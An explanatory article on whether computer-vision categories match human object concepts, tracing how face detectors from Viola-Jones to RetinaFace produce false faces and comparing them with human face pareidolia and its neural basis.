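# Whether learned visual categories in computer vision match human object concepts

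## What would it mean for a machine's category to match a human concept?

Computer vision tries to get machines to recognise what a photograph shows, often by having a program take in an image and return a word such as "dog", "chair" or "person". On most everyday photographs, the program and a person choose the same word, but the program's category may still differ from the person's concept. For example, the two slots and a hole of an electrical socket can look like two eyes and a mouth. People see the face and know that nobody is there, an experience psychologists call face pareidolia. A program that must name the socket usually has only one word to do it with. Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) point out in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* that this word has to convey both the resemblance and the verdict on what is really there. If the program returns "human", we can't tell from the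 word alone whether it treats the socket just as it treats people or whether "human" was merely the nearest available word for something with the layout of a face.

### What the systems learn from and what they return

A classifier assigns an image one label from a list. The best-known list comes from the ImageNet challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training photographs with one label each. The organisers typed category names into image search engines, then paid online workers to check each result against a definition of the category and vote on whether it showed the object. A photograph went into the category once a convincing majority had voted yes.

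The classifier is now almost always a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic steps with millions or more adjustable numbers. It turns the pixels into an intermediate set of numbers, called features, and turns the features into one score per label. During training, a procedure compares the scores with the label that people gave and changes the adjustable numbers slightly so that this label would score a little higher next time. The training labels record what the workers chose but not why they chose it. The finished classifier always returns the highest-scoring label on its list, even when the photograph shows nothing on the list. Researchers call this a closed-set decision.

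A detector has to find objects as well as name them. People prepare its training photographs by drawing a box around every object of the listed kinds. They need to box every one because training treats everything outside the boxes as an example of what the objects are not. The detector returns a set of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. Whoever runs it picks a threshold, and only boxes that score above it count as reported objects. A false positive is a reported object that is not there, such as a face on the socket. A missed object is one that is there but has no box above the threshold.

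Researchers score detectors by comparing their boxes with ones people drew. Under the usual rule, a box is correct if it has the same label as a human-drawn box and the area they share is at least half of the total area they cover. Only one box per object can count as correct, so benchmark counts of false positives include duplicates and poorly placed boxes as well as boxes where there is no such object. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects it finds. Suppose the test photographs contain four dogs, and a detector returns five "dog" boxes: two on dogs (confidence 0.95 and 0.90), one on a garden statue (0.70), one on a third dog (0.60) and one on a bush (0.30). It misses the fourth dog.

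| Threshold | Reports | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 3 | 60% | 75% |

Average precision (AP) avoids having to choose between a strict threshold that misses dogs and a lax one that lets in the statue. In its simplest form, one goes down the list from the highest-confidence box and records the precision each time another real dog appears, with zero for any dog that is never found. Here the values are 100%, 100%, 75% and 0%, and their mean is about 69%. The survey *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018) describes how researchers calculate AP separately for each class of object. AP depends on the confidence scores of the wrong boxes, but not on what those boxes were drawn around. If the 0.70 box had landed on a cushion instead of a statue, AP would be the same, although most people would find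 the statue a much more forgivable mistake.

A vision-language model learns from images paired with text. Some of these models, of which CLIP is the best known, learn to match images with captions. Training moves the numbers that represent an image closer to those for its own caption and further from those for other captions. To sort images with such a model, one writes a short text for each category ("a photo of a dog") and picks the text closest to each image. Other models take an image and a question and generate an answer in words, either a free description or a choice among options listed in the question. In both cases, a category such as "dog" is whatever the model has learned to associate with the words used to name it, rather than a set of photographs that people voted to include.

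### What psychologists mean by an object concept

In *Categories and Concepts*, a chapter in Noba's online psychology textbook, Gregory Murphy distinguishes a category, a set of things in the world, from a concept, a person's mental representation of that set. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also distinguishes a concept from the information a person uses to apply it. That information can mislead someone into taking a tree stump for a dog at dusk, even though their concept of a dog still excludes stumps.

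It is harder to say that a trained system has misapplied its own category than to say this of a person. The system's learned category is the set of images it assigns to a label, together with the features that lead it to do so. An image of a stump that it labels "dog" therefore belongs to the set as much as any other image does. Calling the label an error requires an outside standard, which in practice is what people would say.

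The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) reviews half a dozen theories of how the mind stores concepts and calls the matter unsettled. Some of the facts that any theory must explain are less in doubt. Few everyday concepts have a definition that holds up. Barking can't be part of the definition of a dog, for example, because Murphy knew a dog that lost her bark with age, and nobody thought she had stopped being a dog. Some members of a category are also more typical than others, as a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. According to Rosch and Mervis, typical members share attributes with the rest of their own category and few with other categories. Penguins are less typical birds because they swim and have something like fins, as fish do.

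It can be doubtful whether a less typical object belongs to a category at all. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, found that students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. They disagreed about bookends, and often changed their own answers about such items when asked again. Objects like these may have no correct label against which to judge a machine's answer.

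Any one object also falls under several concepts. A beagle is a dog, a mammal and an animal. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) argued that one level, which they called the basic level, has a special standing. It is the broadest level at which members still share many attributes, have similar outlines and are used with similar movements. Chairs, for example, are all sat on in much the same way. Pieces of furniture have much less in common, while kitchen chairs share most of their attributes with every other chair. People almost always use basic-level names for pictures. According to Noba's chapter, the 1976 work recorded 1,595 basic-level names, 14 narrower ones and one broader one. The level shifts with knowledge, so birdwatchers see a sparrow where other people see a bird.

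Image collections also differ in how specific their categories are. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014), a collection of 328,000 photographs for training object detectors, uses common words such as "dog" and "chair". The candidate categories came partly from children aged four to eight, who were asked to name everything they could see. The ImageNet classification list has included 120 dog breeds since 2012, but no general "dog" category. A classifier trained on it cannot answer "dog", as nearly everyone would at first, and it is marked wrong for confusing two terriers that many people could not tell apart either. Some of the difference between machine and human labels therefore comes from the category list, which is chosen before training starts.

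Resembling a thing is different from being one, but people can use the same name for both, as when they point at a bronze dog and say "that's a dog". Soja, Carey and Spelke (1992), in *Perception, ontology, and word meaning*, explain that this is not a mistake, because the "is" in "this is a bear" means "depicts" when said of a toy and membership in the kind when said of the animal. They were answering Landau, Jones and Smith, who held that people extend names to new objects largely by shape, and whose examples included the giant Oldenburg statue in Philadelphia that locals call "the clothespin". Soja and her co-authors replied that people will also call a bear's footprint "a bear", though it is not shaped like one, and that oranges, moons and ball bearings are all spheres but have different names. They granted that neither side had enough evidence to settle the question. Work with three-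 and four-year-olds in *Intention and Analogy in Children's Naming of Pictorial Representations* favours their view. The children seem to name a picture by what it is meant to represent, with shape as a good clue to that.

Adults don't judge what kind of animal something is by appearance alone. If a raccoon is dyed black, given a white stripe and fitted with a sac of something foul-smelling so that it looks like a skunk, adults say it is still a raccoon. Noba's chapter has children agreeing from about the age of four. Soja and colleagues, citing the same research, put the age at nine, though they add that five-year-olds already deny that a porcupine can be turned into a cactus. But if someone rebuilds a coffeepot so that it looks and works like a bird feeder, people accept that it is now a bird feeder. Beyond appearance, then, an animal's category depends on something like an inner nature,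 while a tool's depends more on what it does.

People don't always use this knowledge when they name things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that comparison by similarity explains quick, unreflective judgments well but considered ones badly. Because a classifier turns an image straight into a label, it is often fairer to compare its output with a person's judgment at a glance than with their considered opinion.

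The socket happens to look like a face, but it fits neither meaning of "is" because it is not a face and nobody made it to depict one. A person can say all of this in a sentence. The label "dog" on a bounding box would be the same for a dog, a statue of a dog and a stump with a dog's outline.

### Four senses of "match"

In the simplest sense, a machine's category matches a human concept if the system gives ordinary photographs the same labels people do. Accuracy measures this for classifiers, and average precision measures it for detectors. Such agreement is difficult to achieve because the members of most categories vary so much. But ordinary photographs mostly show typical objects in their usual surroundings, so very different ways of sorting them can produce the same labels.

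Another test is whether a system and a person make the same mistakes. Two observers who each classify 90 of 100 photographs correctly may fail on the same ten or on ten different ones. Researchers use the term "error consistency" for the overlap beyond what the two accuracies alone would produce.

A match in features would mean that a machine and a person use the same things in the image to label it. In 2011 the ImageNet organisers added a task that required a box around the object, to test whether programs had learned what the object looks like and not just its usual setting. A well-placed box is some evidence of this, but a program could place the box perfectly while relying on one patch of fur inside it. Chen and colleagues stress that a correct label does not show which aspects of the image support it.

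The fourth sense concerns the relations between categories. People see a dog as more like a wolf than like a handbag. A network's features also imply similarities, because the network represents some images with nearly the same numbers and others with very different ones. Researchers call the agreement between these two sets of similarities representational alignment. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026), for example, scores it separately for each of 1,854 object concepts.

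None of these four quite covers the raccoon case, because they all compare responses to images, and the animal's history is not in the image. A system might do well on all four and still have nothing that corresponds to knowing that a statue was never alive. Researchers can at least ask a generative model in words whether a statue was ever alive, but a classifier cannot take a question as input.

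An invented case shows how much the four can differ. Imagine a classifier with the labels "dog", "wolf", "handbag" and "chair". In its training photographs, every dog happens to wear a buckled leather collar, and no wolf does. The classifier learns to use two features, fur and a buckled strap. It labels fur with a strap "dog", fur alone "wolf", a strap alone "handbag", and neither "chair". On 100 new photographs from the same source, the classifier and a person each name 98 correctly.

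The person makes both errors on photographs of dogs at dusk, where it is too dim to tell them from wolves. The classifier gets both of those right because the dogs' collar buckles catch the light. Its own two errors are sharp close-ups of dogs just out of the bath with their collars off, which it labels "wolf". Painting the collar out of any other dog photograph also changes the classifier's label to "wolf", though a person would hardly notice the difference. If similarity is measured by counting the features on which two labels differ, a dog is exactly as close to a handbag as to a wolf, and a wolf is as close to a chair as to a dog.

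## How does a detector come to report a face that is not there?

A face detector examines hundreds of thousands of small patches of a photograph and decides whether each one contains a face. Hardly any of them do, so a detector that is wrong about only one patch in ten thousand can still report dozens of false faces in a single picture. This arithmetic is easiest to follow in the detector that Viola and Jones described in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (2001). That detector is long out of date, but it processed 15 pictures a second on an ordinary computer of its time, and a patient person could work through its tests by hand.

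### Rectangles, windows and a cascade

The detector examines grey-scale pictures through a square window at least 24 pixels on a side. Its basic measurement is the total brightness in one rectangle inside the window minus the total in a neighbouring rectangle. A table of running totals, computed once per picture, gives the sum for a rectangle of any size in four look-ups.

More than 180,000 such comparisons fit in the window, and a training procedure called AdaBoost selects the useful ones. It first finds the single comparison, with a cut-off, that best separates 4,916 hand-marked faces from image patches without faces. Then it gives extra weight to the examples that this comparison got wrong and searches again. After many rounds, it combines the chosen comparisons, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. The earliest choices make sense to a person. One checks whether the eyes are darker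 than the upper cheeks, and another checks whether they are darker than the bridge of the nose.

Even the best single comparison misclassifies at least a tenth of the training examples. A vote among 200 comparisons did much better, finding 95% of faces and accepting only one non-face in 14,084. But the detector has to move its window across the picture in small steps, then enlarge the window by a quarter and repeat, until it has covered faces of every size. On a test set of 130 pictures, it had to check 75,081,800 windows, or about 578,000 per picture. At one error in 14,084, that is about 41 false alarms per picture.

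Viola and Jones therefore arranged many votes in a series, which they called a cascade. A window that fails any stage drops out at once, and only a window that passes every stage counts as a face. The early stages are cheap. One with just two comparisons throws out about half of the non-faces and keeps nearly all the faces. Viola and Jones (2004), in *Robust Real-Time Face Detection*, give the formula for the whole series:

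F = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_K

Here F is the share of non-faces that pass all K stages, and each f is the share that one stage passes out of those that reached it. The same multiplication gives the share of real faces that pass every stage. If there are ten stages, and each passes 30% of non-faces and 99% of faces, then about 90% of faces pass all ten (0.99¹⁰), along with about 6 non-faces in a million (0.3¹⁰). In a picture with 500,000 windows, that is about three false faces, or slightly fewer if some overlap, because the detector merges overlapping boxes into one.

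A rate of 30% is harder to achieve at later stages. A patch that reaches the eighth stage has already passed seven tests for resembling a face, so the eighth stage needs more comparisons to tell it from a real face. Viola and Jones trained each later stage on the mistakes of the stages before it. Their finished detector had 38 stages and about 6,000 comparisons.

The patches that pass all these tests have roughly a face's layout of light and dark, which is all that the comparisons measure. The detector also evens out the contrast of each window to reduce the effect of lighting, and this brings a faint pattern on a wall up to the contrast of a face. The faces it misses also fit this reliance on light and dark. Viola and Jones noticed that it usually failed on a face with covered eyes but still found one with a covered mouth. An electrical socket with two dark slots in the right place has some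 of the pattern this detector needs, which a person in large sunglasses may lack.

### Turning features back into pictures

Many false alarms resemble their label much less than a socket resembles a face. In *HOGgles*, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2013) started with a detector that had reported a car in a patch of sea water. It was a deformable parts model, a leading type at the time, and its features were histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). To compute these, a program divides the picture into small cells and records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within each cell. This preserves outlines but discards colour, overall brightness and the exact position of each edge.

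HOG features are long lists of numbers that nobody can read directly, so Vondrick and colleagues turned them back into pictures. No exact reversal exists, because many different pictures have the same features. From about a million image patches, their program learned roughly a thousand pairs of building blocks, each consisting of a fragment of picture and the fragment of HOG that goes with it. If U stands for the picture fragments, V for the HOG fragments and α for a list of weights, then the same weights approximately rebuild both a picture x and its features y:

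x ≈ Uα and y ≈ Vα

To reverse a set of features, the program finds a few weights for which Vα comes close to y, and then outputs Uα.

They applied this to the highest-scoring false alarms for "person", "chair" and "car" on a standard set of test photographs. The mistakes were baffling in the photographs, where the detector had reported people on cherries and chairs on buses. In the reconstructions, these patches and the sea water looked like people, chairs and cars. Vondrick and colleagues concluded that the features caused these false alarms, and that more training data or a better learning procedure would probably not remove them.

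The car could also come from the reconstruction, because the program fills in missing detail from ordinary photographs and could be adding the car itself. Two tests with online workers help to judge this. In one, workers saw reconstructions of 2,000 patches that did contain an object and chose its name from 20 categories. They were right 38% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing and 19% for workers who saw the line diagrams that researchers normally used to display HOG features. Doctoral students in computer vision were right only 23% of the time with those diagrams. The reconstructions therefore preserve a good deal of information about the object, though they also lose a lot.

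In the other test, people replaced the detector. Vondrick and colleagues took about 5,000 of the detector's top-scoring patches for each of four categories. Around a fifth of these patches were correct detections. For each patch, 25 workers saw only the reconstruction and answered whether it showed the object. The share of "yes" answers was the patch's confidence score for calculating AP.

| Category | AP of people viewing reconstructions | AP of the detector |
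|---|---|---|
| Chair | 63% | 51% |
| Cat | 78% | 58% |
| Car | 83% | 87% |
| Person | 69% | 79% |

If the program had painted a chair into every patch, the workers could not have told correct detections from false ones and would have scored around 20%. They scored far higher, which counts against the suspicion. But other workers who saw the original patches from the chair photographs had an AP of 96%, so the reconstructions had lost much of what separates a chair from a bus. Vondrick and colleagues attribute the loss to HOG. Some of it must come from the reversal, which blurs fine detail, so the 63% is better read as a lower bound on what a perfect learner could get from these features.

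The chair and cat results also complicate the claim that the features were responsible. Workers beat the detector by 12 points on chairs and 20 on cats with no more information than it had, so a better learner could have avoided some of its mistakes. On cars, a better learner could have gained little. The workers did worse than the detector on "person", and Vondrick and colleagues suspected that this was because people readily imagine human figures in abstract drawings.

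HOG computes features by fixed rules that people designed, whereas current detectors learn their features. In *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (2015), a longer version of the work, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues applied the same reversal to a neural network and got blurry pictures that kept the rough shapes and colours of the originals. But they studied false alarms only in HOG, so the cherries and the sea water are evidence about HOG alone. It is plausible that a network's odd mistakes also look reasonable in its own features, but they did not test this.

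### What changes when the features are learned

*RetinaFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2019) describes a neural face detector that researchers still use. It learns its features instead of relying on rectangles or edge directions chosen by hand. The network is first trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and further training on faces adjusts the features. It no longer slides a window over the picture, but it still evaluates many places separately. For a picture 640 pixels square, it scores 102,300 candidate boxes, from 16 to 406 pixels on a side, as "face" against "not face". For the boxes it accepts, it also corrects the position and marks the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. To average less than one false face per picture, it must correctly reject more than 99.999% of the candidates that contain no face.

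The training photographs come from WIDER FACE, a collection of 32,203 pictures in which people drew boxes around 393,703 faces. A candidate box counts as a face if its overlap with a human-drawn box, measured as it is when scoring a detector, is more than 0.5. It counts as background if the overlap is less than 0.3, and candidates in between are not used. Over 99% of candidates are background. To reduce this imbalance, the procedure keeps only the background candidates that the network currently gets most wrong, at least three for each candidate that counts as a face.

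During training, a dog's muzzle, a carved mask and a patch of sky all count equally as background, and the network is not rewarded for rating the mask as more like a face than the sky. It learns to separate faces from whatever else appears in the training photographs. If carved masks are rare in those photographs, training does little to teach the network to classify them as background.

The faces in the data may also contribute to errors. Deng and colleagues graded about 199,000 of them by how easily a person could mark the eyes, nose and mouth. Nearly half (94,095) received the lowest grade, meaning that a person can recognise them only from their surroundings. A detector can't find such faces if it requires two eyes and a mouth, so it presumably learns to accept a pale blur where a head should be, and some of these blurs are not heads. Three quarters of the candidate boxes are in the three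 smallest sizes, which Deng and colleagues note bring a risk of more false positives.

RetinaFace reached an AP of 91.4% on the hardest part of the WIDER FACE test, which contains many tiny faces. The best score has hardly risen since. *Measuring Gender Representation in Animated Films* (2026), which tests RetinaFace and newer detectors on cartoon characters, gives 92% as the state of the art for photographs.

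### What moving the threshold trades away

Viola and Jones measured how many real faces a detector gains for each false one it accepts, using their 130 test pictures, which contain 507 faces. They made the last stages of the cascade stricter or laxer and counted what came out:

| False faces reported | Share of real faces found | Real faces found (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.1% | 386 |
| 31 | 88.4% | 448 |
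| 50 | 91.4% | 463 |
| 95 | 92.9% | 471 |
| 167 | 93.9% | 476 |
| 422 | 94.1% | 477 |

Loosening a strict threshold adds about 62 real faces and 21 false ones, but loosening an already lax threshold adds only one real face and 255 false ones. The detector scores the remaining 30 faces lower than hundreds of things that are not faces. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because it only moves the cutoff and doesn't change the ranking.

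RetinaFace involves the same kind of trade-off. Deng and colleagues ran it on a crowd selfie of a reported 1,151 people, and it found about 900 faces at a threshold of 0.5. With a lower threshold, it might have found more of the real faces, but also some false ones.

Other settings can matter as much. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) tested face detection on passport photographs, stills from security cameras and video. SCRFD, a current detector, found no face in 14.9% of the images, and adding a second detector to catch what it missed reduced this to 3.4%. Another system failed on 22% with its default minimum face size and on 3.3% with a much smaller minimum. Either change also creates more chances for false detections, because the second detector can make its own errors and a smaller minimum size means checking many more small patches.

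A detector's learned category of "face" is hard to define because the network only ranks candidates, and a person chooses the cutoff after training. The same network could report a garden statue as a face on one device but not on another if their cutoffs differ.

Whether a detection counts as false also depends on how people label the test pictures. Five of the 130 pictures that Viola and Jones used contain line drawings of faces, which the labels count as faces to be found. Roth, Yang and Ahuja left out those five pictures, which removed 24 faces from their test. A box around a drawn face was therefore correct in the first evaluation and not scored in the second. If the labels had included only real human faces, it would have been a false positive.

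### Pictures with no human face in them

Test sets for face detection long consisted almost entirely of pictures with at least one face, which is a poor way to find out what a detector does when there is none. Nada, Sindagi and colleagues (2018), in *Pushing the Limits of Unconstrained Face Detection*, built a set of about 6,400 pictures to fill this and other gaps. Some show people in rain, snow, haze or bad light. More than half, 3,450 pictures, are what they call distractors, with animal faces, hands or other things that a detector might take for a human face. They tested four detectors, all trained on WIDER FACE and all older than RetinaFace:

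| Detector | AP without distractors | AP with distractors | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 56.4% | 52.1% | 4.3 |
| S3FD | 76.1% | 72.5% | 3.6 |
| SSH | 72.5% | 69.5% | 3.0 |
| HR-ER | 76.7% | 74.2% | 2.5 |

Adding pictures without faces can't change how many real faces a detector finds. It can only add false positives, which lower AP only when they score higher than some of the real faces. The drops therefore show that all four detectors gave higher scores to some animals, hands or other objects than to some real faces. Nada and colleagues call the decline drastic, which seems too strong. The detectors were already 23 to 44 points short of a perfect score on the pictures with faces, so distractors accounted for a small part of the total shortfall. The figures also don't show how many of the 3,450 pictures received a face box at an ordinary threshold, or whether the boxes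 were on muzzles or on hands.

*OmniFaceRig* (2026), a system for animating the faces of three-dimensional characters, needs to find faces on animals as well as on people. A standard tool trained only on human faces found 92% of the human characters' faces and between 12% and 18% of the animals'. That was too few animal faces for the system's purpose, but for someone who wants only human faces it would be a false-positive rate of 12% to 18%, on characters that may well look more human than real animals do. A different model, after further training, found between 85% and 89% of the animal faces and still found 90% of the human ones. Whether a detector counts an animal's face as a face seems to depend largely on which examples people train it on. Objects that merely look like faces are another kind of near miss, and Hamilton, Stent and colleagues found in *Seeing Faces in Things* that RetinaFace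 usually reports no face in them.

*Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) provides counts of the kind that the 2018 test lacks, but for whole people rather than faces. Detectors that take the name of their target as text searched for people in 4,400 forest pictures that contained none. At a threshold of 0.25, OmDet-Turbo reported at least one person in 43% of the pictures and GroundingDINO in 27%. Some of the confident reports were on small objects on the forest floor. A third detector, OWLv2, reported no one.

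OWLv2's lack of false reports is weak evidence of its accuracy, because each detector has its own confidence scale and a score of 0.25 may be harder to reach on some than on others. A detector that rarely scores anything above 0.25 will make few false reports at that threshold, but it may also report few of the people who are there. After further training for the search task, OWLv2 began to report a few people who were not there, while the other detectors' false reports fell substantially.

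## Do face detectors see faces in the same objects as people?

People see faces in clouds, taps and burnt toast without trying to. *A behavioral advantage for the face pareidolia illusion in peripheral vision* describes two competing explanations. One is that people look directly at something ambiguous and interpret it as a face. The other is that the brain constantly searches the surroundings for faces and responds too readily to face-like patterns. If this search is responsible, an illusory face is much like a detector's false positive, and it makes sense to ask whether the two occur on the same images. The comparison is weaker if interpretation is responsible, because a face detector doesn't reinterpret what it has found.

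### How the brain responds to an illusory face

Interpretation takes time, so Wardle, Taubert and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain*, measured how quickly the brain responds. They used 96 photographs: 32 of human faces, 32 of objects with an illusory face, and 32 of similar objects without one, such as an ordinary pepper paired with one that seems to have a face. Online workers rated how easily they could see a face in each photograph, from 0 to 10. The average ratings were 10.0 for the human faces, 6.3 for the illusory faces and 0.7 for the ordinary objects.

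In the main experiment, 22 people saw each photograph for a fifth of a second while sensors around their heads recorded the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. This technique, magnetoencephalography (MEG), can follow changes over a few thousandths of a second. The participants only had to judge whether each photograph tilted left or right, so they had no reason to look for faces.

Wardle and colleagues then trained a simple program to work out from the recordings which kind of picture a person was seeing. Its accuracy at telling illusory faces from ordinary objects was highest about 160 milliseconds after the picture appeared, the same moment that its accuracy at telling human faces from objects first peaked. That timing is early for a deliberate reinterpretation, and it supports the view that illusory faces begin as quick errors of face detection. Accuracy peaked again at about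 260 milliseconds for human faces, but not for illusory ones.

Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, reanalysed the same recordings and compared them with two idealised patterns, one in which the brain responds to illusory faces as it does to real faces, and one in which it responds to them as it does to objects. The match with the face pattern peaked at 165 milliseconds, with a correlation of 0.08 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match), and the match with the object pattern peaked at 255 milliseconds, with a correlation of 0.20. Even at 165 milliseconds, the object pattern fitted better. The brain therefore seems to process these objects partly like faces for a moment, and mostly like objects within about a quarter of a second. People go on seeing the face for much longer, as Wardle and colleagues point out, so the early response may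 start the illusion without fully explaining it.

Electrodes inside the brain give a more direct measurement. In *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings*, Cerrahoğlu, Jacques and colleagues (2025) recorded from 44 epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate their seizures. The patients watched six pictures a second, mostly of ordinary objects, with every sixth picture showing a human face or a face-like object. At 182 recording sites, the brain responded differently to face-like objects than to other objects, and 162 of those sites (89%) also responded selectively to human faces. Of the 753 sites selective for human faces, only 21.5% were also selective for face-like objects. At the sites selective for both, the response to face-like objects was about a quarter as strong as the response to human faces. Illusory faces thus seem to weakly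 activate part of the brain's ordinary face system.

### The Faces in Things dataset

To compare people with detectors, researchers needed many pictures in which people see a face that isn't there. Hamilton and colleagues used CLIP to search 5.85 billion web images for phrases such as "accidental faces" and "faces in things". The search gave about 20,000 candidates, according to *AI pareidolia*, an article from MIT CSAIL, the laboratory where much of the work took place. Hamilton's mother, a retired banker, spent hundreds of hours drawing boxes around the faces and answering questions about each one. The researchers checked her work and removed pictures that contained the face of an actual person or animal. The resulting dataset, Faces in Things, has about 5,000 images.

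The annotator rated 69% of the faces as easy to spot. About a quarter looked human to her, 21% looked like animals, 21% looked like cartoon characters, and most of the others looked like robots, aliens or nothing in particular. She also judged that 53% were designed to look like faces. A designed face is a depiction, so a detector that reports a face on a bronze dog is making a different mistake from one that reports a face in an electrical socket. Hamilton and colleagues' scores don't separate these two mistakes.

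They ran RetinaFace, a neural face detector trained on photographs of people, on the 30% of the images they had set aside for testing. They measured average precision as usual, but counted a box as correct if it matched the box around an illusory face. A high score therefore means the detector reports faces where a person sees them. A detector that reported only real human faces, which is what most users want, would score zero.

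Hamilton and colleagues tested RetinaFace with two different networks for computing its features, MobileNet and ResNet50. They tested each as released and after further training on various kinds of picture. As a control, they trained one version further on more human faces, in case extra training alone made a difference. For the others, they replaced 90% of the human training pictures with new ones and kept the remaining 10% so that the detector would still detect human faces.

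| Further training | AP with MobileNet | AP with ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Human faces (control) | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Illusory faces | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Illusory and animal faces | 36.4% | 31.7% |

The released detectors missed nearly all the illusory faces. Chen and colleagues later tried another version of RetinaFace on close crops of the same faces, and it reported a face in 51 of 4,522, or 1.1%. This is lower than the AP figures partly because AP gives some credit for low-confidence boxes, while Chen and colleagues counted only the faces that the detector reported.

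RetinaFace's 51 detections were concentrated in certain crops. It detected a face in 2.5% of the crops that looked human to the annotator and 0.7% of the rest, and in 1.5% of the easy crops and 0.2% of the hard ones. The detector therefore agrees somewhat with people about which objects look most like a face, even though it rejects almost all of them. YOLOv8, a general object detector, detected a person in 8.6% of the crops, but probably not because of the faces. On 400 of the photographs, it detected a person in 6.25% of the face crops and 6.5% of crops taken from the background. Some vision-language models label about half of these objects human, though that may depend more on the question asked than on the face.

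Computer vision systems also miss animals that people see in clouds. Horovicz, Hel-Or and Moses (2026), in *Diamonds in the Sky*, cut 250 clouds out of 50 photographs of the sky. People saw animals in some of them, but neither CLIP nor OneFormer, a system that names and outlines objects, found any. The researchers then used an image generator to alter each cloud to look more like each of nine animals. They kept a result only if OneFormer recognised the animal and the picture still closely resembled the original cloud. Only 60 of 2,250 attempts passed, and these came from 23 clouds. The researchers report a strong correlation between the animals that passed and the ones people saw in the unaltered clouds. It seems that people notice a real resemblance in the picture, and that OneFormer needs a slightly stronger one to recognise the animal.

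### Why training on animals matters

Training RetinaFace on pictures of animals improved its score on illusory faces, which are faces seen in objects, even though none of the animal pictures contained one. Of everything Hamilton and colleagues tried, only training on illusory faces themselves helped more. Distorting the human training pictures with blur, noise, fog or a filter that keeps mainly outlines helped slightly, and most other distortions did not help at all. Training on illusory faces also improved the detection of animal faces.

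A likely reason is that animal faces vary more than human ones in colour, texture and proportions. To detect the faces of an owl, a pug and a horse, a detector has to rely less on skin and hair and more on what the three have in common, such as two eyes above something central, an arrangement many objects share. In a version of RetinaFace trained on both animal and illusory faces, the features for animal faces were close to those for illusory faces, and both were separate from those for human faces. When Hamilton and colleagues trained a detector to also label each face as human, animal or illusory, it confused animal faces with illusory ones more often than it confused either with human faces.

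So illusory faces, like animal faces, are something a detector reports or ignores largely because of its training examples.

Hamilton and colleagues say that training on animals roughly doubled performance and closed about half of the gap between a detector trained on human faces and one trained on illusory faces. With ResNet50, animal training did close half of that gap, and the score more than quadrupled. With MobileNet, it closed less than 30%. Even the detector trained on illusory faces was far from matching the annotator. It's hard to know how high a score is possible, because only one person drew the boxes, and a second person might have drawn some of them differently.

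Hamilton and colleagues suggest that people see faces in things partly because their ancestors needed to notice animals. In MIT CSAIL's article, Hamilton gives the examples of spotting a lurking tiger and seeing which way a deer is looking. This idea goes well beyond what the detectors show, though it is attractive because the experiment can't be done on people, whose experience of faces nobody can control. Hamilton and colleagues didn't try training on cartoons or drawings, which also show faces and vary a great deal, so animals may not be special. Pictures of animals might also help for another reason, such as getting the detector used to one large face instead of a crowd of small ones. The control used the same human pictures as before, so it would not rule this out.

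The experiment changed only what a network learned, whereas the explanation for people has to be that evolution built in a broad face detector. Children see faces in objects by the age of three to five, and perhaps much earlier, so a person probably doesn't need years of looking at animals first. Evidence from other species could help test this explanation, since monkeys also have to watch for predators. Hamilton and colleagues cite work in which rhesus monkeys looked longer at objects with illusory faces, much as people do. Cerrahoğlu and colleagues call the evidence on other species mixed and say that more recent work suggests the illusion is specific to humans. If so, the need to spot predators can't be the whole explanation.

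Pietro Perona, a Caltech engineer who was not involved, told MIT CSAIL that learning from examples, including animal faces, "goes only half-way to explaining the phenomenon".

### When random patterns look like faces

Hamilton and colleagues proposed a model to explain why people see faces in some textures more than in others. In the model, a face is a set of M regions, each of which must contain one particular feature. With M = 4, these features could be a left eye, a right eye, a nose and a mouth. Marks that could pass for each kind of feature are scattered at random over the picture, and λ is the average number of each kind per region.

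For random events of this sort, the chance that a region contains exactly one feature of the right kind is λe^(−λ), and the chance that it contains none of a given wrong kind is e^(−λ). There are M − 1 wrong kinds, and all of them have to be absent. Multiplying these together gives the chance that one region is right:

λe^(−λ) × e^(−(M−1)λ) = λe^(−Mλ)

All M regions have to be right at once, so the chance of a face is this expression multiplied by itself M times:

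P = λ^M × e^(−M²λ)

The first factor grows with λ, because more features make it likelier that the right ones are present. The second shrinks, because more features also make it likelier that a wrong one spoils the face. To find the best balance, take the logarithm, M ln λ − M²λ, and set its slope, M/λ − M², to zero. The peak is at λ = 1/M. Since there are M kinds of feature, this means an average of one feature of any kind per region. For M = 4 the chances are:

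| λ | Features of any kind per region | Chance of a face, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.10 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 7.2 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 1.00 | 4 | 0.01 |

A blank wall has too few marks to make a face. A gravel path has many dark spots that could be eyes, but it also has spots where the cheeks and forehead should be. Even at the peak between these extremes, the chance of a face at any one position is only about 7 in 100,000, but a picture has many positions and sizes at which a face could appear.

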